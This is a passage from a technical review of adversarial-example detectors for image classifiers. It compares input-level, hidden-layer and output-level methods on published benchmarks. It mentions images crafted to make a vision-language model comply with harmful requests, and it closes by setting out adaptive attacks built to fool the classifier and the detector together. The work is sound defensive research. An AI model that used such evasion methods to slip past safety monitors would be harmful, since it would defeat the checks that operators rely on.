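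CIFAR-10 photographs have no such border, and Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between clean CIFAR-10 images and adversarial examples from their own attack. Black borders therefore can't explain the high AUCs that Hendrycks and Gimpel got on CIFAR-10. Those AUCs are probably due in part to the size of the perturbations. Hendrycks and Gimpel's FGSM step of 10 on the 0–255 scale moves a CIFAR-10 image by an L2 distance of up to 2.2, whereas the Carlini-Wagner attack fooled a CIFAR-10 network with an average distance of only 0.17.

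### Classifiers trained on pixels

A detector can also learn from examples to distinguish clean images from adversarial ones. In 2017, Gong, Wang and Ku trained a separate neural network to do this. They used the same method as Metzen and colleagues did for their small network, except that the detector's input is the image instead of a hidden layer's output.

When Carlini and Wagner rebuilt this detector, it flagged nearly all FGSM and JSMA examples on MNIST. A version trained on their own attack correctly classified 98% of new examples from that attack. On CIFAR-10, however, the detector had a true positive rate of 70% and a false positive rate of 40%. They concluded that detectors working directly on pixel values were too simple to succeed, because telling images apart requires the deeper features a neural network extracts.

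A pixel classifier can run without access to the protected model, but its training examples have to come from attacks on some model. It can therefore detect attacks on other models only if those attacks leave similar patterns in the pixels.

### Testing a batch of images

A perturbation too small to identify in one image may still show up in the statistics of many. Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, compared a batch of suspicious inputs with a batch of clean ones using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). With a similarity function $k$, such as a Gaussian that falls with distance, its square is

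$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \overline{k(x,x')} + \overline{k(y,y')} - 2\,\overline{k(x,y)}.$$

The bars denote averages over pairs of images. The first two terms compare images within each batch, and the third compares images across batches. If the average similarity is 0.6 both within and across batches, the result is zero. If the average across batches falls to 0.5, the result is 0.2.

Grosse and colleagues resampled the images 10,000 times and recomputed the difference each time to estimate how often chance alone would produce one as large. If the answer was less than 5% of the time, they concluded that the batches came from different sources. The test therefore raises a false alarm on about one clean batch in 20.

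On MNIST, the test detected batches of 50 FGSM images in all 200 trials, though the perturbation was large (0.275 on the 0–1 scale). It needed batches of 100 to detect JSMA. Even 500 images weren't enough to detect an attack on decision trees that changes about one pixel per image. The test also worked on Android malware and medical data, usually with batches of 10 to 50.

Grouping the images by their true class reduced the number needed for JSMA on MNIST from 100 to 50. But a defender doesn't know the true class of an attacked image, and grouping by the classifier's label left the number at 100.

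The test cannot identify which inputs in a batch are adversarial. The trials also used batches containing only adversarial examples, while a real attacker could spread a few among thousands of ordinary inputs. Carlini and Wagner found that the test failed against the Carlini-Wagner attack even on all-adversarial batches of 100 MNIST images and 10,000 CIFAR-10 images.

### FeatureLens

A detector can compute its own summary of the image instead of using raw pixels or the classifier's hidden layers. Image forensics does this to find traces of editing, such as unusual noise or inconsistent edges. The summary can be compared with regularities that research on natural-scene statistics has found in ordinary photographs. For example, most of a photograph's energy lies in low frequencies, which are gradual changes in brightness, rather than in fine detail.

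*FeatureLens*, from December 2025, applies these ideas to adversarial examples. It reduces each image to 51 numbers:

| Features | Number | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 9 | How energy divides between coarse and fine detail, and the shape of the spectrum |
| Gradient | 39 | How sharply brightness changes between neighbouring pixels, and in which directions |
| Edge and texture | 2 | The density of edges and the average response to striped filters |
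| Distribution | 1 | The MMD between the image and a set of normal images |

The detector standardises these numbers and passes them to a small classifier with 1,000 to 30,000 parameters. In the experiments, this classifier was a support vector machine, a small neural network or XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees. XGBoost relied most on the share of energy in the middle frequencies, the evenness of the spectrum and one of the gradient directions.

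The adversarial images came from FGSM, PGD, the Carlini-Wagner attack and DAmageNet, a ready-made collection of adversarial photographs. Each attack dataset had 3,000 clean and 3,000 adversarial images. When training and testing used the same attack, accuracy ranged from 97.8% to 99.85% across the three classifiers and four sources. On attacks missing from the training data, it ranged from 86.17% to 99.6%. This is much better than the pixel classifier's CIFAR-10 result, though the two tests used different images and attacks.

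The detector's ranking of images carried over to new attacks better than its threshold did. After training on FGSM, the XGBoost version had an average accuracy of 92.4% on the other test sets, but an average AUC of 0.994. It gave nearly all adversarial images higher scores than clean ones, so a better threshold would have avoided many of the errors. A defender can't choose that threshold without knowing how the new attack's scores are distributed, but could use clean images to set a threshold with a chosen false positive rate.

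*FeatureLens* also tested images designed to make a vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text, comply with harmful requests. Detection accuracy was 86.8% when the perturbation budget was 16 on the 0–255 scale and 98.2% when it was unlimited. These attacks don't target an image classifier, so the result supports the claim that the features help protect different kinds of model.

The paper's theoretical argument is much weaker than its experiments. According to one theorem, a straight boundary can separate a clean image $x$ from its adversarial copy $x'$ if their feature vectors $\phi(x)$ and $\phi(x')$ are far enough apart. The proof places the boundary halfway between the two vectors. That works for any two images with different features, including two clean ones, so the theorem doesn't show that one boundary can separate clean images in general from adversarial ones.

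### What the pixels can't show

An input-level detector has no access to the weights of the classifier it protects, so it can't determine which changes will mislead that classifier. A perturbation aligned with the weights has a far larger effect than a random one of the same size, but the detector can't distinguish the two from the pixels alone. It can learn which patterns are common in attacks, but not whether a new pattern is harmful.

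It can therefore flag harmless changes. Grosse and colleagues measured an MMD of 0.105 between ordinary MNIST test images and the training images. Attacking the test images with FGSM at a budget of 0.07 raised this to 0.281, but mirroring the digits instead raised it to 0.306.

A detector can also make mistakes because of its reference data. *Shapes are not enough* (2026) describes a detector trained on clean and adversarial examples of simulated physics events. At strict thresholds, around 80% of clean events passed, and the detector labelled some real clean events as adversarial. A frequency-based image detector could react to a new camera or a different compression setting. Hidden-layer detectors have this problem too, but the classifier may have learned to filter out some of this variation before it reaches a late layer.

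This insensitivity to the classifier can be useful, because an input-level detector can flag a perturbation even if the classifier's label and scores remain normal. Knowing about a failed attack could help an operator identify a malicious user before a later attempt succeeds.

### Confidence scores

The cheapest output-level detector checks how confident the classifier is and requires no extra forward pass. Hendrycks and Gimpel measured how far the softmax probabilities $p$ are from an equal division among the $K$ classes:

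$$D(p) = \sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \ln(K p_i).$$

With ten classes, the score is 2.30 if one class has a probability of 1, and 1.61 if two classes have 0.5 each. The detector flags low scores. It easily detects attacks that stop when the wrong class reaches a probability of around 50%, because classifiers are usually more confident than that on clean images.

Many attacks keep altering the image after its label has changed. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, tuned several standard attacks to produce confident errors. On ImageNet, the classifier's average confidence was 75.5% on clean images and 99.7% on images from BIM. A detector that flags low confidence would therefore rank BIM images as less suspicious than clean ones, as the uncertainty score did in Ma and colleagues' tests. An attacker can cause this without knowing that the detector exists.

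Grosse and colleagues gave the classifier an extra output class and trained it to assign adversarial examples to that class. This also requires no extra forward pass, but it means retraining the classifier. On MNIST, the retrained classifier assigned over 99% of FGSM examples and 84% of JSMA examples to the new class, while accuracy on clean images fell from 99.2% to between 98.0% and 98.8%. Carlini and Wagner found that on CIFAR-10 this detector raised as many false alarms as the pixel classifier.

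### Feature squeezing

Feature squeezing tests whether a prediction survives a simplification of the image. A clean photograph of a cat should still look like a cat to the classifier with fewer colours or a slight blur, while the simplification may remove an adversarial perturbation. Xu and colleagues used three kinds of simplification, or squeezers:

- Bit-depth reduction rounds each pixel to one of a few values. With 4 bits there are 16 values, so 0.40 and 0.42 both become 0.40.
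- Median smoothing replaces each pixel with the median of a small window, which removes isolated specks.
- Non-local means averages each patch with similar patches elsewhere in the image.

The suspicion score is the largest total change in the softmax probabilities $F$ across the squeezers $s_j$:

$$S(x) = \max_j \sum_i \big|F(x)_i - F(s_j(x))_i\big|.$$

Suppose the classifier gives the altered cat photograph a 90% probability of being a dog and 10% of being a cat, but gives the smoothed copy 20% and 80%. The score is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4. If the probabilities for a clean photograph change only from 90% and 10% to 80% and 20%, the score is 0.2. The CIFAR-10 threshold was 1.14, so the detector would flag only the altered photograph.

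Each squeezer adds one forward pass. The best combination used two squeezers on MNIST and three on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Xu and colleagues set the threshold using clean images, though they chose the combination by its results on the attacks:

| Dataset | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.2% | 4.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 84.5% | 4.9% |
| ImageNet | 85.9% | 8.3% |

These averages depend on the mix of attacks. Six of the 11 attacks on CIFAR-10 were versions of the Carlini-Wagner attack, and the detector caught at least 98% of the examples from each. It caught only 55% of BIM examples and 21% of FGSM examples, even though FGSM is the simplest attack in the set. Xu and colleagues suspect that squeezing removes small perturbations well but leaves too much of larger ones. Metzen and colleagues' hidden-layer detector, by contrast, was better at detecting larger perturbations.

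The true positive rate also falls at a stricter threshold. At a false positive rate of 1.28% on CIFAR-10, feature squeezing caught 62% of successful attacks. MagNet, a similar detector that uses a trained autoencoder instead of fixed squeezers, caught 50%. At a false positive rate of 0.40% on MNIST, MagNet did better, catching 96% compared with 79% for feature squeezing.

Squeezing harder also damages clean images, so it doesn't solve the problem. On CIFAR-10, median smoothing raised accuracy on adversarial images from 2% to 77% but lowered it on clean images from 94.8% to 89.3%. Each clean image that changes class after smoothing could cause a false alarm. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021) describes a variant by Liang and colleagues that adapts the amount of smoothing to the image's complexity. The variant flags an image if its label changes, so it can protect a service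 that returns only labels.

### Disagreement under dropout

The test can also alter the network instead of the image. Dropout is a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. The second score of Feinman and colleagues keeps dropout on after training, runs the same image through the network $L$ times and measures how much the outputs vary. If $F_r$ is the vector of probabilities on run $r$, the score is

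$$U(x) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{r=1}^{L}\|F_r(x)\|_2^2 - \Big\|\frac{1}{L}\sum_{r=1}^{L}F_r(x)\Big\|_2^2.$$

If every run gives the same probabilities, the score is zero. If half the runs give "cat" a probability of 1 and the other half give "dog" a probability of 1, the first term is 1, the second is 0.5 and the score is 0.5.

Carlini and Wagner used 30 runs instead of the original 50 and found that the number hardly mattered above 20. On MNIST, with a false positive rate below 1%, the detector caught 96% of FGSM and JSMA examples. Against the Carlini-Wagner attack, it caught 75% of examples on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10. It was the hardest to evade of the ten detectors they tested.

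The dropout score works only if the runs disagree. *Adversarial Artifact Detection in EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2022) explains that Feinman and colleagues expected high uncertainty for adversarial examples near the data manifold. They assumed that examples on which the network is very confident lie further from it, where a distance-based score could find them, so they combined the dropout score with kernel density.

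### How the scores change under noise

Feature squeezing and the dropout score measure how much the output changes, but not which class it moves towards. *The Odds are Odd* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) bases its test on that direction. If an attack has made the network classify a cat as a dog, adding random noise to the image should partly undo the perturbation and move the scores back towards "cat", whereas adding noise to a real photograph of a dog shouldn't favour any particular class.

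For an image with the label $y$, the test looks at how noise $\eta$ changes the logit of every other class $z$ relative to that of $y$:

$$g_{y,z}(x,\eta) = \big[Z(x+\eta)_z - Z(x+\eta)_y\big] - \big[Z(x)_z - Z(x)_y\big].$$

It averages this change over many noisy copies, then subtracts the mean $\mu_{y,z}$ for clean images, and divides by the standard deviation $\sigma_{y,z}$. It flags the image if the result exceeds a threshold $\tau_{y,z}$ for any class $z$.

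Suppose the altered cat photograph has a logit of 12 for "dog" and 7 for "cat", so the "cat" logit minus the "dog" logit is −5. With noise, the average logits are 9 and 8, so the difference is −1, a change of 4. If the same change has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1 for clean dog photographs, the standardised score is 3.5. A threshold of 2 would flag the image, and the class whose score exceeds its threshold by the most, here "cat", is a guess at the correct label.

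The difference between two logits equals the difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities, so the operator needs only the softmax output. But every ordered pair of classes has its own mean, standard deviation and threshold, and there are 90 such pairs in CIFAR-10 and 999,000 in ImageNet.

The test caught 99.1% of PGD examples on Roth and colleagues' most accurate CIFAR-10 classifier, with a false positive rate of 0.2%. On five ImageNet classifiers, it caught at least 99.6%, with false positive rates from 0.3% to 1.9%. Against the L2 Carlini-Wagner attack on a smaller CIFAR-10 network, it caught 91.6%, with a false positive rate of 4.8%. An additional classifier trained on the noise statistics recovered the right label for most adversarial images, with 92.7% accuracy on PGD examples for the most accurate CIFAR-10 classifier.

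*Efficient detection of adversarial images* randomly alters an image's late principal components to test how close it is to a class boundary, on the assumption that adversarial images lie closer than clean ones. But Roth and colleagues found that their adversarial images were slightly further from the nearest boundary, at an average L2 distance of 0.37, compared with 0.27 for clean images. The adversarial images were unusual because the correct class surrounded them in most directions. Adding noise raised the probability of that class faster than any other, though not enough to make it the classifier's new label.

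The test takes a lot of computation. Roth and colleagues used three types of noise at several strengths and made 256 noisy copies for each combination. With five strengths per type, the test would need 3,840 forward passes per image. They found that using only the best combination, with fewer copies, made the test about ten times faster without a large loss of performance.

The test assumes that adversarial examples are less stable under noise than clean images. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) objects to this assumption. Examples from standard attacks are less stable, but an adversarial example doesn't have to be.

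### Access and cost

The detectors differ in what they require from the classifier and how many extra times it has to run:

| Detector | What it requires from the classifier | Extra forward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Late components, pixel classifier, MMD or *FeatureLens* | Nothing | 0 |
| Confidence score | Probabilities | 0 |
| Extra class | Retraining | 0 |
| Feature squeezing | Probabilities | 2 or 3 |
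| Dropout score | Dropout layers and control over them | 30 to 50 |
| Noise test | Logits or probabilities | 256 per type and strength of noise |

The first row leaves out the detector's own computation, which is small for *FeatureLens* but could be substantial for a large pixel classifier. The extra passes can run in parallel, so they don't necessarily multiply the delay, but they still add computation.

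### Confident errors

An output-level detector can miss a confident error that persists when the input is altered. One of the detectors that Carlini and Wagner examined blurs each image by averaging blocks of 3 × 3 pixels. The blur undid 80% of low-confidence adversarial examples on MNIST. High-confidence examples, made with about three times the perturbation, remained misclassified after blurring, so comparing the labels before and after the blur would not detect them.

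The output also contains much less information than the hidden layers. Each logit is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's activations, plus a constant. If that layer has 512 activations and there are ten classes, the detector receives ten logits instead of 512 activations. It can't detect any change to the activations that leaves those logits the same, however unusual the activations become. Running altered copies of the image through the network gives the detector more logits, but it still doesn't see the activations that produced them.

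An altered photograph of a cat could therefore have the same scores as a clean photograph of a dog, and keep those scores when it is blurred or has noise added. A detector that uses only those scores could not tell the two photographs apart. In Fort and Lakshminarayanan's experiments, most hidden layers still indicated the correct class after an attack had changed the classifier's label.

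## Results when the attacker ignores the detector

Most of the detection rates reported for these detectors come from separate tests, each with its own classifier, images and attacks. Ranking the detectors fairly requires studies that test different kinds under the same conditions. The few such studies suggest that detectors that use the hidden layers often catch attacks that can't be seen in the final scores. But input-level detectors do better in some of the comparisons, especially when the perturbation is large, so the studies don't show that checking the hidden layers is better than checking the pixels.

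### The best depth depends on the attack

Metzen and colleagues trained their small detector network at several depths of the same CIFAR-10 classifier. For each attack with an adjustable budget, they used the smallest budget that cut the classifier's accuracy below 30%, so the attacks did similar damage.

For FGSM and BIM, the detector worked best in the middle of the network. Metzen and colleagues point out that the layers before this position have already extracted fairly abstract features, while the feature maps still have the image's full resolution. For DeepFool, the detector worked best at the last position.

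The DeepFool result agrees with Wójcik and colleagues, who found that DeepFool images resemble clean ones until the last layers. The BIM result is harder to reconcile with their work, because they found the same late separation for PGD, which is nearly the same attack. But Wójcik and colleagues measured how much an image's activations differed from clean ones, whereas the other group trained a network on attacked images, and such a network can learn a faint pattern as long as it is consistent.

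This experiment doesn't settle whether a hidden layer is better than the input, because Metzen and colleagues don't state whether their earliest position reads the raw image. A detector attached to a deeper layer also has the advantage that it can use all the trained layers before it. A separate network with as many layers, trained on pixels alone, might close some of the gap.

### Retests with a stronger attack

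Carlini and Wagner compared detectors of all three kinds in 2017, using their own attack. They concluded that six of the ten detectors were much less effective than researchers had believed, even when the attacker made no attempt to evade them. The table gives true positive rates, with false positive rates where Carlini and Wagner report them:

| Detector | What it reads | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
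| Pixel classifier (Gong and colleagues) | Input | 98% accuracy | 70%, with 40% false positives |
| Late principal components (Hendrycks and Gimpel) | Input | Works because of the black borders | No detectable difference |
| MMD test (Grosse and colleagues) | Batch of inputs | Fails with 100 images | Fails with 10,000 images |
| Small network (Metzen and colleagues) | Early hidden layer | – | 81%, with 28% false positives |
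| First stage of the cascade (Li and Li) | First convolutional layer | 62%, with 37% false positives | 56%, with 40% false positives |
| Kernel density (Feinman and colleagues) | Last hidden layer | Works | Fails |
| Extra class (Grosse and colleagues) | Output of a retrained classifier | 98.5% | 70%, with 40% false positives |
| Disagreement under dropout (Feinman and colleagues) | Output over 30 runs | 75% | 95%, false positives not reported |

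A true positive rate $t$ and a false positive rate $f$ give one point on a detector's ROC curve. Joining that point to the two ends of the curve with straight lines gives an area of

$$\frac{1 + t - f}{2}.$$

On CIFAR-10, this is 0.77 for Metzen's network, 0.65 for the pixel classifier and 0.58 for the first stage of Li and Li's cascade. So one hidden-layer detector did better than the pixel classifier and the other did worse. None of the three would be usable in practice, because even the best flags more than a quarter of clean images.

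The ranking also changes with the dataset. On MNIST, the pixel classifier was nearly perfect, while Li and Li's first stage did only slightly better than it had on CIFAR-10. Testing only on MNIST would have suggested that detection works better on pixels than inside the network.

Carlini and Wagner also report that Li and Li's full cascade wrongly flags 98% of clean CIFAR-10 images, but this figure may be too high. In their description, the cascade accepts an image only if every stage accepts it. In Li and Li's design, an image leaves the cascade as soon as one stage accepts it, so adding stages can only reduce false alarms. The first-stage figures are the same under either rule.

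Kernel density fails on CIFAR-10 because it flags images with low density, which tends to pick out the original image instead of the adversarial one. Carlini and Wagner compared each test image with the closest adversarial example they could find for it. In 80% of cases, the adversarial example had the higher density, meaning that its activations looked more typical of its new class than the original's did of the correct class.

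However, Ma and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.914 for kernel density on CIFAR-10 against the same attack. They used a different classifier, and the attack settings and bandwidth may have differed too. Such choices can evidently make the same detector look good or useless.

Dropout has the best CIFAR-10 result in the table, and it uses only the network's output. Its 95% result is hard to interpret without a false positive rate.

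### Moving feature squeezing inside the network

The most direct comparison between the output and the hidden layers keeps the detector and changes where it looks. Jonas and Evans, in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Defenses Using Internal Layers*, did this with feature squeezing. They compared activations instead of final scores, averaging the difference over all $n$ activation layers:

$$S(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\ell=1}^{n} d\big(h_\ell(x),\, h_\ell(s(x))\big).$$

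Here $s(x)$ is the simplified copy and $d$ is the cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine similarity. The classifier already processes the simplified copy, so the change doesn't require another forward pass.

The tests of both versions used a CIFAR-10 DenseNet and 10,000 FGSM images, with false positives kept below 5%. The original method caught 12% of the attacks with the best squeezer, a 2 × 2 median filter, while the version that compares hidden layers caught 98%.

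This is strong evidence that the hidden layers contained information about these attacks that the original comparison missed. Some of the improvement could come from replacing the original distance measure, the sum of absolute differences between probabilities, but a better measure can't recover information that the final scores don't contain.

The test also favoured detection in the hidden layers. Xu and colleagues found that feature squeezing was weakest against FGSM, and Wójcik and colleagues found that FGSM leaves traces even in early layers. The perturbation budget was 0.1 on the 0–1 scale, more than three times the usual 0.031. A perturbation that large is often visible in the pixels too, so the result doesn't show that a detector needs the hidden layers to find it.

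### Eight detectors on the same attacks

The review *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* includes a broader experiment, with eight detectors facing the same attacks on the same classifiers. Five of the eight need a brief introduction:

- NSS, short for natural scene statistics, computes 18 statistics of how each pixel's brightness compares with its surroundings and passes them to a support vector machine.
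- MagNet appears only in part. The experiment uses its autoencoder's error in reconstructing the image, which makes it an input-level detector here.
- DNR trains support vector machines on several late layers and rejects an image if their combined confidence is low.
- SFAD, from the same research group as the review, replaces those machines with neural networks that can decline to answer.
- NIC learns what clean activations look like in each layer and how one layer's activations relate to the next layer's.

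The MNIST columns below cover 19 combinations of attack and budget. The CIFAR-10 columns cover FGSM with a budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale. All figures are percentages, and the true positive rates count only attacks that fooled the classifier:

| Detector | What it reads | MNIST, average caught (lowest) | MNIST, false positives | CIFAR-10 FGSM, caught | CIFAR-10 FGSM, false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
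| NSS | Input | 77.2 (0.0) | 0.0 | 87.6 | 6.6 |
| MagNet | Input | 78.7 (5.0) | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| LID | Hidden layers | 76.1 (57.4) | 1.2 | 53.0 | 3.8 |
| DNR | Hidden layers | 67.2 (48.2) | 10.0 | 32.1 | 10.0 |
| SFAD | Hidden layers | 90.0 (66.5) | 10.8 | 67.9 | 10.9 |
| NIC | Hidden layers | 99.8 (98.8) | 10.1 | 43.6 | 10.1 |
| Kernel density and dropout | Last hidden layer and output | 53.0 (0.0) | 2.3 | 35.0 | 7.3 |
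| Feature squeezing | Output | 94.6 (67.0) | 5.3 | 29.3 | 5.1 |

NIC has the best average on MNIST, but it flags a tenth of clean digits. If 1 input in 10,000 were adversarial, NIC would raise about 1,000 false alarms for every attack it caught, compared with about 25 for MagNet. The table doesn't show how many attacks NIC would catch with a threshold as strict as MagNet's.

One way to compare detectors despite their unequal thresholds is to discard any that another beats on both detection and false-alarm rates. On the MNIST averages, this leaves NSS, MagNet, feature squeezing and NIC. MagNet catches slightly more attacks than LID with fewer false alarms, and feature squeezing does the same compared with SFAD. The remaining four are two input-level detectors, one output-level detector and one hidden-layer detector, so no single level is best by this comparison.

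The input-level detectors' detection rates vary widely between attacks, which the averages don't show. NSS caught every FGSM and BIM image on MNIST, but only 2.5% of those from an L-infinity version of the Carlini-Wagner attack, and almost none from JSMA. NIC's detection rate never fell below 98.8%. That consistency is valuable to an operator who doesn't know which attack to expect, provided the false alarms are tolerable.

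NIC no longer leads on CIFAR-10. Against FGSM with a budget of 8, NSS caught twice as many attacks as NIC, with fewer false alarms. But the review describes NSS as poor against subtler attacks on datasets other than MNIST, namely Carlini-Wagner, DeepFool, JSMA and the L1 and L2 versions of PGD.

An input-level detector can depend heavily on the size of the perturbation. On CIFAR-10, MagNet caught 0.7% of FGSM images at a budget of 8, 3.1% at 16 and 100% at 32. LID improved more gradually, from 53.0% to 81.2% and then 94.2%, while feature squeezing stayed at around 30%.

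The review also trained the detectors on different data. It trained LID and the combination of kernel density and dropout separately on each attack, then tested them on new images from that attack. It trained NSS only on PGD, and the other five detectors only on clean images. LID's results are therefore the most likely to fall against an unfamiliar attack.

### How strong were Layer Regression's rivals?

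Mumcu and Yilmaz report the comparison that most clearly favours the hidden layers. They tested Layer Regression and seven other methods against seven attacks on six classifiers and two datasets. Layer Regression had the highest average AUC, at 0.976. VLAD, which compares the classifier's output with that of CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, was second at 0.829. Feature squeezing averaged 0.42, which is worse than guessing.

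Feature squeezing tended to rank attacked images as safer than clean ones in 56 of its 84 tests. Its lowest AUC was 0.005, against an attack on VGG19 with CIFAR-100. Reversing its rule, so that it flags images whose scores change unusually little, would have given an AUC of 0.995. Layer Regression scored 0.999 in the same test.

The likely cause is that these attacks push an image far into the wrong class, so squeezing changes its label and confidence less than it changes a clean image's. The final scores therefore did contain a clear sign of the attack, but the detector treated smaller changes as a sign of a clean image.

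Reversing the rule everywhere wouldn't work, because feature squeezing had an AUC of up to 0.995 in its normal direction on LeViT, another CIFAR-100 classifier. Choosing the better direction for each of the 84 tests raises feature squeezing's average AUC from 0.42 to 0.77, though a real defender couldn't do this. Layer Regression would still be well ahead, but the remaining gap measures its advantage much better.

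Five of the other rival methods were designed to help the classifier recover the correct label by altering the image, for instance with JPEG compression or random resizing. Mumcu and Yilmaz turned them into detectors by flagging any image whose label changed. A yes-or-no rule like this has only one point on its ROC curve, so its AUC is $(1+t-f)/2$, where $t$ is the fraction of attacked images flagged and $f$ is the fraction of clean images flagged. If the alteration changes the labels of 4% of clean images and no attacked ones, the AUC is 0.48. Several of the scores are close to that, which means only that the alteration rarely changed a label.

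VLAD was also at a disadvantage because Mumcu and Yilmaz had built it to protect systems that recognise actions in 30-frame video clips, and here they applied it to single images. When they compared the two methods on video, the gap nearly closed, with an average AUC of 0.93 for Layer Regression and 0.91 for VLAD. VLAD was ahead in one of the four tests.

The baselines include no other hidden-layer detector, such as LID or the Mahalanobis detector, so the results can't show whether comparing layers is better than examining them one at a time.

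In the journal version, Mumcu and Yilmaz compared Layer Regression with a stronger baseline, EPS-AD. This input-level detector adds noise to an image and uses a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, to judge how natural the results are. The test used 1,000 ImageNet images, three classifiers and the same seven attacks. Both detectors had an average AUC of about 0.99. EPS-AD was slightly ahead on ResNet50, and Layer Regression was slightly ahead on VGG19 and the vision transformer.

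The comparison between EPS-AD, which checks the input, and Layer Regression, which checks the hidden layers, is the most closely matched because both detectors learn only from clean images. It suggests that the pixels contain enough information to detect these attacks, at least for a detector with a detailed model of natural images. EPS-AD did considerably worse when the PGD budget fell from 8 to 4 on the 0–255 scale, while Layer Regression did about as well. A smaller perturbation changes the pixels less, but if it still changes the label, it must have a large effect somewhere in the network.

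### Attacks missing from the training data

*FeatureLens* compares its detector, which uses 51 image features, with HSGL, a hidden-layer detector that records which ReLU units are active and groups images with similar patterns. When each detector was trained and tested on the same attack, the XGBoost version of *FeatureLens* was at least 99.5% accurate and HSGL was at least 98.1% accurate. On attacks missing from the training data, *FeatureLens* averaged 92–98% accuracy, depending on the training attack, while HSGL averaged 84–86%.

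HSGL's AUC also fell, from about 0.99 to between 0.84 and 0.86, whereas the AUC of *FeatureLens* stayed above 0.99 on average. Because AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, a threshold unsuited to the new attack can't explain HSGL's drop. HSGL had apparently learned activation patterns specific to one attack.

How a detector is trained seems to affect its performance on unseen attacks at least as much as whether it examines the input or the hidden layers. The evidence doesn't show that input-level detectors generalise better as a rule. NSS, which works on the input, is also a small classifier on hand-designed image statistics, and it failed on several attacks that differed from its PGD training examples. HSGL is only one hidden-layer detector, and another, the Mahalanobis detector of Lee and colleagues, kept an AUC above 0.95 against BIM after training on FGSM alone. Layer Regression and EPS-AD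 avoid the problem by never training on attacks, and they tied even though the first examines hidden layers and the second examines the input.

An attack can also be unfamiliar to a detector because the attacker built it on a different network. The review trained a substitute for each classifier, attacked the substitute and sent the images to the original. Kernel density with dropout became worse at detecting BIM, L-infinity PGD and Carlini-Wagner images made this way. LID became ineffective against BIM and PGD on CIFAR-10. Both detectors were trained on examples made for the protected classifier, and examples made for another network may disturb that classifier's activations differently.

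### Running costs

Mumcu and Yilmaz timed the detectors on the same computer:

| Detector | What it reads | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| Layer Regression | Hidden layers | 0.0004 |
| Feature squeezing | Output | 0.0382 |
| VLAD | Output, compared with CLIP's | 0.1431 |
| EPS-AD | Input | 2.9998 |

Feature squeezing is about 95 times slower than Layer Regression because of its extra forward passes. EPS-AD is slower still because it runs a large generator.

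However, some hidden-layer detectors are slow, as NeuroTrace's graphs show, and some input-level detectors need little compute, as the small classifiers in *FeatureLens* show. Hidden-layer detectors can use features that the classifier has already learned, with little extra compute. An input-level detector must either compute its own features, which takes EPS-AD a great deal of compute, or rely on simple statistics.

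### Uneven tests

Teams usually find that their own detector performs best, as happened with Layer Regression, *FeatureLens* and the modified version of feature squeezing. This can happen without dishonesty, because researchers spend months adjusting their own method and often run the others with default settings. Mumcu and Yilmaz chose Layer Regression's layers partly by its results against the attacks in their tables, but didn't try reversing feature squeezing's rule. The review is less exposed to this problem, because SFAD was only one of its eight detectors and didn't perform best.

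Where an adversarial example is easiest to detect depends on the attack. A large L-infinity perturbation changes every pixel and is easy to detect in the input. An attack that stops just past the class boundary is easier to detect from the output, while one that continues far past it is easier to detect from the late hidden layers. Changing the perturbation budget or the number of attack steps can therefore change how the detectors rank.

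Mumcu and Yilmaz left out clean images that the classifier mislabelled. This helped any detector that looks for a mismatch inside the network, but it did little for input-level detectors, which have no access to the label.

A cleaner experiment would train detectors of equal size on the same examples, using the pixels, one hidden layer or the final scores as input, and compare their true positive rates at a 1% false positive rate. It would also test them on attacks left out of training, including some with very small perturbations. Metzen and colleagues' comparison of depths and Jonas and Evans's experiment with modified feature squeezing came close, but neither included all three inputs.

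## Attacks designed to evade the detector

An attacker who controls only the image can still influence the score of a detector in the hidden layers, as with one that works on pixels, because the activations depend on the image. If the attacker has the parameters of both the classifier and the detector, they can compute how each pixel affects the detector's score, just as FGSM does for the classifier's loss. They can then treat the two as one larger network and look for an image that the classifier mislabels and the detector doesn't flag.

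Attacks designed to evade the detector have succeeded against detectors that check a network's inputs, hidden layers or outputs. Some detectors force the attacker to perturb the input more, but the increase is often too small for a person to notice.

### Two goals in one objective

Metzen and colleagues attacked their own hidden-layer network in the paper that introduced it. Their attacker maximises

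$$(1-\sigma)\,J_{\text{cls}}(x, y) + \sigma\,J_{\text{det}}(x, 1),$$

where $J_{\text{cls}}$ is the classifier's loss for the correct label $y$, and $J_{\text{det}}$ is the detector's loss for the answer "adversarial". The first term is large when the classifier is wrong, and the second is large when the detector rates the image as clean. With σ at 0 the attack ignores the detector, and with σ at 1 it ignores the classifier.

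The attack is a version of BIM that takes the sign of each gradient before combining them:

$$x_{n+1} = \mathrm{Clip}\Big\{x_n + \alpha\big[(1-\sigma)\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla J_{\text{cls}}) + \sigma\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla J_{\text{det}})\big]\Big\}.$$

The step size α was 0.25 on the 0–255 scale. With σ at 0.3, each step moves a pixel value by 0.25 if the classifier and detector gradients have the same sign, meaning that the same change helps to fool both. If the signs differ, the value moves by only 0.25 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.1, in the direction that misleads the classifier.

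Setting σ to 0.3 or 0.4 brought the detector close to chance and cut the classifier's accuracy to below 30%, even with a perturbation budget of only 1 on the 0–255 scale. Metzen and colleagues counted only images that fooled the classifier, since an attacker can always evade the detector by leaving the image unchanged.

Carlini and Wagner avoid having to choose σ by treating "adversarial" as an extra class. Suppose the classifier has logits $Z_F$, and the detector has a score $Z_D$ that is positive for images it flags. The combined function $G$ keeps the classifier's logits for the ordinary classes and gives the extra class the score

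$$G_{\text{adv}}(x) = \big(1 + Z_D(x)\big)\,\max_{k} Z_{F,k}(x).$$

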